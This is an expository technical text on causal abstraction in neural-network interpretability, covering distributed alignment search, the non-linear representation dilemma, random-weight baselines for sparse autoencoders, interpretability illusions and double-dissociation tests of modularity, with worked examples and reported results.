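With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, swapping p in the algorithm changes the base to (1, 1), so the output should become "true". If neuron 1 stored p, replacing its value with the source value, 0.60, would have the same effect. But the sum is then 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the network still outputs "false", so neuron 1 does not store p. If we instead rotate both hidden vectors back by 20 degrees, replace the base's first coordinate with the source's, and undo the rotation, the neurons have the values 0.60 and 1.28, and the network outputs "true". An interchange intervention that changes coordinates before the swap and changes them back afterwards is called a distributed interchange intervention.

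### Distributed alignment search

Nobody knows in advance which rotation to use for a trained network. Distributed alignment search, or DAS, learns one:

1. The researcher writes down an algorithm and chooses a layer and the number of dimensions for each of the algorithm's variables.
2. DAS starts with a random rotation of the layer.
3. For many pairs of base and source inputs, it swaps the chosen rotated coordinates and compares the network's output with the algorithm's.
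4. It adjusts the rotation by gradient descent to make the outputs agree more often, while the network's own weights stay fixed.

The score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

In their main experiment, Geiger and colleagues (2023) trained a small ReLU network to compare two pairs of objects. The answer is true if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, so it is true for (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) but false for (A, B, C, C). An obvious algorithm first decides whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. If the base is (A, B, C, D) and we take the value of "the left pair matches" from the source (E, E, F, G), the answer should change from true to false.

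The network solved the task perfectly, so its ordinary outputs couldn't show whether it used this algorithm. These are the best accuracies in the first layer for three hypotheses about what the layer stores, where guessing would give about 0.50:

| Stored in the layer | DAS | Search over groups of neurons | Neuron axes closest to the DAS rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| whether each pair matches | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
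| only whether the left pair matches | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| the identity of the first object | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

The layer stores both comparisons, but in directions that run across many neurons. The search over neurons covered only groups of neighboring neurons, which is probably why another choice could score 0.73. We don't know the best possible score for neurons. The accuracies were measured on the same examples DAS used to learn the rotations, and each is the best of three attempts.

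The best DAS score for the hypothesis that the layer stores both comparisons fell to 0.67 in the second layer and 0.53 in the third. We would expect this if the later layers had already combined the comparisons into an answer. So an algorithm can describe a network well and still fail to describe a particular layer.

#### A perfect score for a misleading variable

A high score doesn't always mean that the layer stores the variable in the form the algorithm suggests. Geiger and colleagues also studied BERT, an older language model, on pairs of sentences that differ in one word. For example, "a man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies "a man is talking to someone in a car". DAS found directions in the ninth layer that seemed to store whether one word implies the other, with an accuracy of 1.00.

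A search within these directions then found the identities of the two words with an accuracy of up to 0.98. The layer was storing the two words, so swapping both also swapped the relation between them. The same check on the network for pairs of objects gave only about 0.51, so that network stored whether the objects matched rather than which objects they were.

They also applied DAS to untrained networks that performed at chance. It couldn't raise the accuracy in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was far larger than the 16-dimensional input. DAS can therefore find directions that behave like a variable the network never learned, if it has enough random structure to search.

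### Degrees of faithfulness

The theory's exact condition covers every matching intervention. Geiger and colleagues could check them all for a version of the network with three possible objects and hand-set weights. This version has 81 possible inputs, which gives 81 × 81 = 6,561 combinations of a base and a source for each of the two comparisons, and 531,441 when the comparisons come from different sources. For a language model, researchers can test only a sample, and the match is rarely perfect.

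Geiger and colleagues therefore also define approximate abstraction, which measures how faithful a description is. It requires choosing how to compare the two models' results, what probability to give each intervention, and how to summarize the comparisons in one number. Interchange intervention accuracy scores each pair of outputs as the same or different and averages the scores.

One of their examples, slightly simplified, compares the last digit of a sum with the sum of the last digits. For 17 + 25, the last digit of the sum is 2, but 7 + 5 is 12. The results agree unless the digits carry, which happens for 45 of the 100 possible pairs of last digits, and then they differ by 10. The description is therefore right 55% of the time, with an average error of 4.5 and a largest error of 10. All three summaries are correct, but a guarantee depends on the largest error. Geiger and colleagues note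 that safety may require a perfectly faithful description for some inputs and not for others. An average over ordinary inputs wouldn't show whether the description fails on the rare inputs that matter.

### Scores for language models

DAS also works on larger models. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) applies it to the language model Alpaca, using a version that learns during the search how many dimensions each variable gets. In the original version, researchers have to choose this number themselves.

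Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built a benchmark that compares ways of finding a variable inside a model. In one task, the variable is the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice science question. In another, it is the 1 that we carry when adding two-digit numbers. For the base 17 + 25 and the source 30 + 47, swapping the carry should change the answer from 42 to 32, because 0 + 7 doesn't carry. These are interchange intervention accuracies for Llama 3.1 8B at the best layer:

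| What the researchers swap | Answer position | Carried 1 |
|---|---|---|
| directions learned by DAS | 84% | 65% |
| selected coordinates of the activation vector | 82% | 58% |
| selected principal components | 83% | 56% |
| selected sparse autoencoder features | 67% | 55% |
| the whole activation vector | 72% | 45% |

It isn't surprising that DAS did best, since it is the only one of these methods that learns its directions from the algorithm's predictions. The others use those predictions only to select from existing coordinates or features. The autoencoder's features were no better than the coordinates they were meant to improve on. Mueller and colleagues call these coordinates neurons, but in these tasks they belong to the residual stream, so the result doesn't show how well neurons in a feed-forward layer would do.

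The evidence for a carried 1 is weak. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may have no such variable, or may represent it non-linearly. Kantamneni and Tegmark's work makes the first explanation plausible, because a model that adds by combining angles may not need to carry. If so, the algorithm would be wrong rather than the translation, but we can't tell from a low score which of the two is wrong.

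*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that methods with non-linear components were substantially better at finding variables in a competition based on the benchmark. This could mean that some variables are stored non-linearly, but a more flexible translation also has more ways to succeed by chance. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) examines whether causal abstraction is still informative when translations can be non-linear.

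## How free the translation from neurons to features may be

Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that causal abstraction can match almost any network to almost any algorithm for the same task if the translation can be any reversible map. Researchers who allow only linear translations may miss variables that a network stores nonlinearly, but if they allow very flexible ones, they learn little about the network from a match.

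### What the theorem says

The theorem covers interchange interventions. For any network and algorithm that meet five conditions, there are reversible translations, one for each layer, under which every such intervention gives the algorithm's answer. The conditions are:

- We can number the possible inputs one by one, as with texts and digital images.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information.
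- In every layer, each possible answer has some activation vector that leads to it.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to give each of the algorithm's variables its own coordinate, in the right order, with at least one to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues consider these conditions reasonable. They prove that transformers with random initial weights almost surely lose no information, if we ignore rounding. The condition on answers can fail for language models with large vocabularies, but it seems to hold in practice.

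### A translation that contains the answer

A small example shows how the construction works. Suppose a network computes "p and q" for two yes/no inputs, and its hidden layer has the activations

h1 = p × q, h2 = p + 2q

The network outputs "true" when h1 is above 0.5. This layer has already computed the answer, and nothing later uses h2. The claim that the layer stores p and a later step combines p with q is therefore false, but we can make it pass every test.

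We number the four inputs from 0 to 3 and let the translation turn each activation vector into a code that contains the number twice:

| p, q | Activations | Code |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 0, 1 | (0, 2) | (1, 1) |
| 1, 0 | (0, 1) | (2, 2) |
| 1, 1 | (1, 3) | (3, 3) |

We then let the first entry of the code store p, where 0 and 1 mean "no" and 2 and 3 mean "yes". With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 0) as the source, replacing the base's first entry with the source's gives the code (2, 1). No input produces this code, so we can choose which activation vector it stands for. With p = 1 and q = 1, the algorithm answers "true", so we choose an unused vector with h1 above 0.5, such as (1, 4). There are twelve mixed codes like this one and infinitely many unused vectors for each answer, so we can reach a score of 100%.

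The general proof does the same thing layer by layer. It gives every activation vector that occurs a code in which each entry alone identifies the vector. Swaps create new codes, and the proof assigns each new code to an activation vector from which the remaining layers produce the algorithm's answer. In the example, we combined p with q ourselves when we built the translation, and the network never combines them after this layer.

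Zaghw and colleagues make the related point that agreement between two models under matching interventions doesn't show where in the network each of the algorithm's variables is. The worry predates neural network interpretability. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* recounts how the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that loose definitions of running a computation are trivial. The theorem shows that stricter causal requirements don't solve this problem if the translation is unrestricted, although many people assumed they would.

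### Perfect scores for untrained networks

The proof uses complete knowledge of the network and its inputs, so it doesn't show that anyone could find such a translation by training. Sutter and colleagues therefore repeated distributed alignment search (DAS) with a reversible neural network in place of the rotation.

The first task was to compare two pairs of objects. Rotations found the two comparisons in the first layer but not in the third. With the non-linear translation, the scores were close to perfect in all three layers, so they no longer showed where the network stores the comparisons. A network with random weights also scored over 80%, where guessing would give about 50%. The score for the hypothesis that a layer stores the identity of the first object stayed at about 50% with every kind of translation, probably because the reversible network was too small.

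They also tested Pythia, a family of open language models, on texts in which one of two named people gives something away and the model must name the recipient. The algorithm's only variable records whether the giver is the first or the second person mentioned. For models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, they found perfect translations even when the weights were random. This goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. Perfect translations are possible in random networks because the score depends on outputs after a swap, and the translation determines which activations the later layers then receive.

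The most direct test used networks whose algorithm was known. Let a, b and c say whether each of three pairs of objects matches. The task is to compute "(a and b) or (b and c)", which is the same as "b and (a or c)". Sutter and colleagues trained some networks to store "a and b" and "b and c" in the second layer, and others to store "b" and "a or c". They then tested each network for both algorithms, with these approximate scores from the second layer on:

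| Variables that the network learned to store | Variables in the tested algorithm | Linear translation | Non-linear translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a and b", "b and c" | the same | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "a and b", "b and c" | "b", "a or c" | 0.75 | almost 1.00 |
| "b", "a or c" | the same | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "b", "a or c" | "a and b", "b and c" | 0.65 | 1.00 |

With a linear translation, we can tell which algorithm each network learned. With a non-linear one, we can't.

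### Restricting translations to linear maps

The false claim about "p and q" fails under every linear translation. When we swap coordinates in a linear translation, the change in h1 is a linear function L of the difference between the source's activations and the base's. Three of the swaps then contradict one another:

1. With base (0, 1) and source (1, 0), the answer should become "true", so L(0, −1) must be above 0.5.
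2. With base (1, 1) and source (0, 0), it should become "false", so L(1, 3) must be at least 0.5.
3. With base (1, 0) and source (1, 1), it should stay "false", so L(1, 2) must be at most 0.5. But L(1, 2) is the sum of L(0, −1) and L(1, 3), which is above 1.

Requiring the translation to be linear thus allows a wrong claim to fail but doesn't guarantee that it will. A rotation of a 4,096-dimensional space has about 8.4 million adjustable numbers. Geiger and colleagues had already found that DAS could raise scores in untrained networks with very wide layers. In Pythia, the linear translation sometimes scored higher on the task than the model, so the translation may have learned part of the task.

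Another justification for linear maps is that neurons and attention heads can read a linear feature immediately. Neuroscientists often make a similar assumption about which information one part of the brain can easily read from another. But being easy to read shows only that linear features are convenient, since a network can also decode a non-linear feature in several steps, as the onion networks do.

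*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* gives an example where it isn't obvious whether a restriction should apply. A circuit receives two pairs of objects. It computes D1, which records whether the first pair matches, and it computes the final answer, D2, directly from all four objects. We can translate D1 and D2 reversibly into two variables that record whether each pair matches. The translated circuit then seems to compare each pair and combine the results, although the original never checks the second pair separately. To set the first variable to "match" in the original circuit, we have to replace the mechanism for D2 with one that compares the second pair, so the intervention itself adds the missing comparison.

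No linear translation does this, because whether the second pair matches depends on whether D1 and D2 agree. Requiring the translation to be linear would therefore exclude the example. The philosophers and computer scientists who present it argue that the choice of restriction should depend on what we want from the explanation, particularly how well it predicts behavior and generalizes. They don't propose a single restriction for all cases.

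#### Rotations or all invertible matrices

Allowing only rotations needs a separate justification, since rotations can't separate features whose vectors aren't perpendicular. Yao and colleagues' work on changes of coordinates suggests that this justification depends on the location in the model. In the queries and keys of an attention head, a test that allows only rotations could succeed for one set of weights and fail for another that computes the same function. This objection is weaker in the residual stream.

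### Limiting complexity

Researchers could also allow non-linear translations but limit their size, because a small translation has less room to compute the answer itself. Sutter and colleagues followed the largest of their Pythia models through training. The model began to solve the task with the two names after about 3,000 steps. A translation with eight layers was nearly perfect from the start of training, while translations with one or two layers became perfect only later. The scores of linear translations rose roughly in line with the model's own performance.

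The complexity that a match requires is therefore informative, and it falls as the model learns. These results still don't establish where to set the limit on complexity. A one-layer translation is simpler than an eight-layer one, but nobody has shown that a network can use exactly what a one-layer translation finds.

Researchers had the same debate about how powerful a probe may be. They tested probes on arbitrary labels, plotted accuracy against complexity, and measured how much information it takes to describe the probe, but none of these settled the debate. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to weigh a translation's complexity against its accuracy, and recommend deciding case by case.

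### Testing on unseen inputs

A translation built like the one in the proof has an entry for each input it was built from and does not cover new ones. In the main Pythia experiment, the test sentences were new but could contain names from the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues tested with entirely different names, they could no longer find a translation that worked for the random model. For the trained model, the non-linear translation was still perfect and the linear one did reasonably well.

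This is good evidence that the perfect scores for random models depended on familiar names. It also shows that the choice of test inputs matters, since new sentences alone did not reveal this dependence.

But testing on new inputs doesn't rule out every wrong algorithm. In the experiments with three pairs of objects, the objects were random lists of numbers, and the researchers drew new ones for the test. The non-linear translation still matched networks to the algorithm they had not learned. A translation that has only memorized its training inputs should fail on new objects, but one that has learned to compute "a or c" itself can succeed.

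### What untrained networks reveal

An untrained network is a useful null model because it should lack the structure researchers hope to find. If a method gives it the same score as a trained network, the score can't be evidence that training produced that structure.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, made this comparison for sparse autoencoders. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced each trained weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance. They then trained autoencoders on the residual streams of the trained and random models. As a further control, they gave every token in a trained model a new random vector each time it appeared.

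For each autoencoder, a language model described a sample of 100 directions. It then used each description to judge whether the tokens marked in a text were the ones that activate the direction. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for these judgments overlapped between trained and random weights, while those for the control with random token vectors were close to chance. In the smallest models, the scores for random weights were relatively low.

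With random weights, the directions mostly responded to one token or a few, but with trained weights they became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. Heap and colleagues measured this by how widely a direction's activation was spread over tokens, and they recommend such measures and random baselines as routine checks.

A transformer with random weights still gives each word a consistent starting vector and passes much of that information on. The activations can therefore contain a direction that responds to one word even though the model never learned it. Heap and colleagues suggest that random layers may preserve sparse structure already in the text, or add some of their own, but they don't settle which.

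### Interventions through silent pathways

Misleading successes can occur even when translations are restricted to rotations. According to Sutter and colleagues, Makelov and colleagues showed in 2024 that swapping a linear subspace can change a model's behavior by activating a parallel pathway rather than by controlling the intended feature.

Suppose neuron 1 is 1 for French text and −1 for English text, but nothing later reads it. Neuron 2 is 0 on every input, but the model would switch to French if it were 1. The model normally chooses its language by another route. The direction (1, 1) mixes the two neurons. With English as the base and French as the source, the swap looks like this:

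| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| English base | −1 | 0 |
| French source | 1 | 0 |
| English base after swapping along (1, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| English base after swapping both neurons | 1 | 0 |

Swapping along (1, 1) makes the model switch to French, as if this direction stored the language, yet the direction plays no part in how the model normally chooses a language. Neuron 1 carries information about the language, and neuron 2 supplies an effect that no ordinary input produces. When we swap both neurons completely, the output doesn't change. In a real model, also swapping a larger part of the activations may not reveal the problem, because the larger swap changes other features too, so a weaker effect has several possible explanations.

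Wu and colleagues replied that these illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating interventions and needn't be a fundamental flaw. They also argued that what counts as an illusion depends on the definition of causation, and Jørgensen and colleagues made the same point in 2025. Atticus Geiger, who helped develop causal abstraction, co-wrote both the original paper and the reply.

The direction (1, 1) is a cause of the model's language if a cause is anything that reliably changes the output when we change it, but not if a cause must also have this effect in ordinary runs. We can use the direction to make the model speak French under either definition. To explain how the model chooses a language, we need the stricter definition, or at least a check that the activations after a swap resemble those that real inputs produce.

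### Whether linearity is a finding or a rule

A single study that uses DAS can find only linear representations, because the search considers only rotations. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* lists work on arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall, games and other topics, all of which assumes that linear maps can find the variables if they exist. It adds that, as of August 2025, nobody knew of a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model. This is weaker support for the linear representation hypothesis than it may seem, because researchers had mostly searched among linear translations.

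Requiring translations to be linear can still lead to findings if networks can fail the test. Linear translations distinguished between networks that had learned different algorithms, and the translations' scores rose as Pythia learned its task. These results are evidence about particular variables in particular networks. Sutter and colleagues were inclined to take the Pythia result as support for linear representation in general, but they couldn't give a formal argument for this.

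Flexible non-linear translations can match almost anything, so a higher score for one isn't evidence against linearity. Researchers can instead test a specific non-linear form chosen in advance. Csordás and colleagues did this for the onion networks when they tested whether length encodes position, and Kantamneni and Tegmark did something similar when they fitted numbers to a helix. Few patterns fit such a narrow hypothesis, so a match is more informative than one found by a general search.

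### Damaging one function at a time

Neurologists conclude that two abilities rely on separable parts of the brain if damage to one region impairs only the first and damage to another impairs only the second, a pattern called a double dissociation. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) looked for this pattern in artificial networks in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*.

One method multiplies a network's activation vector by a matrix Q, assigns one group of the new coordinates to each of two functions, and leaves the rest as a remainder. It then sets one group to zero, translates the vector back to neuron activations, and measures the damage. Q can be restricted to reordering the neurons, to rotating the space, or to any invertible matrix that doesn't stretch some directions too much more than others.

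Any invertible matrix, even a useless one, gives modular features in the sense of causal abstraction. A double dissociation also requires the network to keep performing one task after researchers erase the coordinates for the other.

To measure this, Saha and colleagues use an index:

index = smaller intended drop in accuracy − larger unintended drop

with negative values replaced by 0. They tested recurrent networks with 256 neurons that receive noisy evidence about motion and color, together with a signal that says which of the two to report. These are the average accuracies of ten networks:

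| What they erased | Motion task | Color task |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| motion coordinates | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| color coordinates | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| remainder | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The intended drops are 36.4 and 31.4 percentage points, and the unintended ones are 3.6 and 2.6. The index is 31.4 − 3.6 = 27.8 points, or about 0.28. Erasing the remainder harms both tasks about equally, so it isn't just noise.

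The index was close to zero for single neurons and for rotations at every group size tested. A researcher who allowed only rotations would have concluded that these networks don't separate motion from color.

Saha and colleagues also used regression to find the single direction that best predicts the strength of the motion, and another for color. These directions explained about three quarters of the variation, but erasing one changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Each function seems to need about 15 dimensions.

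In another experiment, each network learned 11 tasks. For one pair of tasks, the network had either to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus or to report the stronger of two stimuli. The result depended on the network's activation function:

| Allowed matrix | Index with softplus | Index with tanh |
|---|---|---|
| assigns whole neurons to tasks | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
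| invertible matrix | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The softplus networks had many specialized neurons and the tanh networks had few, yet both had separable groups of coordinates. Every rotation is also an invertible matrix, so the best possible score in the last row can't be lower than the best possible score in the row above. The softplus score is lower in the last row, which shows that the search doesn't always find the best matrix.

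#### Controls for the flexible matrix

An invertible matrix has many adjustable numbers, so Saha and colleagues checked whether it could create a dissociation where the network had none. In the networks for motion and color, the learned matrices had an average index of 0.26 in this test, compared with 0.0009 for random matrices with the same amounts of stretching and 0.010 for matrices trained on shuffled answers.

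The random matrices are a weak control because a random group of coordinates is unlikely to match either function. Shuffling the answers is a better control because it keeps the search and removes only the connection with the tasks. A stricter test uses the correct answers for tasks that should share mechanisms. For example, comparing two stimuli separated by a delay requires everything an ordinary comparison does, plus memory. For this pair and another overlapping pair, the best index under any setting was about 0.05 with softplus and almost zero with tanh. The matrix was just as flexible as before, but it produced no clear dissociation.

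The training method is another reason to trust these results more than a high score from a flexible version of DAS. Saha and colleagues trained the matrix only so that each group of coordinates would contain enough information for its own task, without using the outputs of interventions. But they used an estimate of the damage to choose among saved versions of the matrix, so the final test isn't completely independent of how they found the matrix.

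The experiments don't rule out silent pathways. In the example with French and English, erasing the direction (1, 1) from the French activations (1, 0) leaves (0.5, −0.5), which changes the normally inactive neuron 2. Zeroing a group of coordinates could similarly harm a task by creating activations that never otherwise occur in the network. This would have to happen separately for each task to produce a double dissociation, which is less likely but possible.

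#### Vision and language models

The evidence for larger models is weaker. Saha and colleagues measured only which images or sentences were close together in each group of coordinates, although the abstract says that content and style in vision models, and syntax and meaning in language models, separate when researchers erase subspaces. In the vision model Swin-Base, an image's nearest neighbors in the style coordinates shared its style 16 times as often as its neighbors in the content coordinates did. The ratio was about 7 for rotations and close to 1 for reordered neurons. In Pythia 410M, a sentence's neighbors in the meaning coordinates matched its grammar only 6% as often as its neighbors in the grammar coordinates did.

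Like a probe, these results show what information the coordinates contain, but not whether the models use it. To test whether they do, Saha and colleagues propose erasing the content coordinates and checking whether the model gets worse at recognizing objects but can still judge textures.

The controls show that the method can fail on vision models. Random labels for content and style gave ratios close to 1. The method also couldn't separate the content of handwritten-digit images from the digit shown, which was expected because the content determines the digit. In the ResNet family of image classifiers, even the correct labels for content and style gave little separation.

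None of these controls applies the method to an untrained vision or language model with the correct labels. Heap and colleagues' results make this omission important, because random layers can preserve a lot of structure from their inputs. Images in the same style share colors and textures before any network processes them, so an untrained model might separate style from content too.
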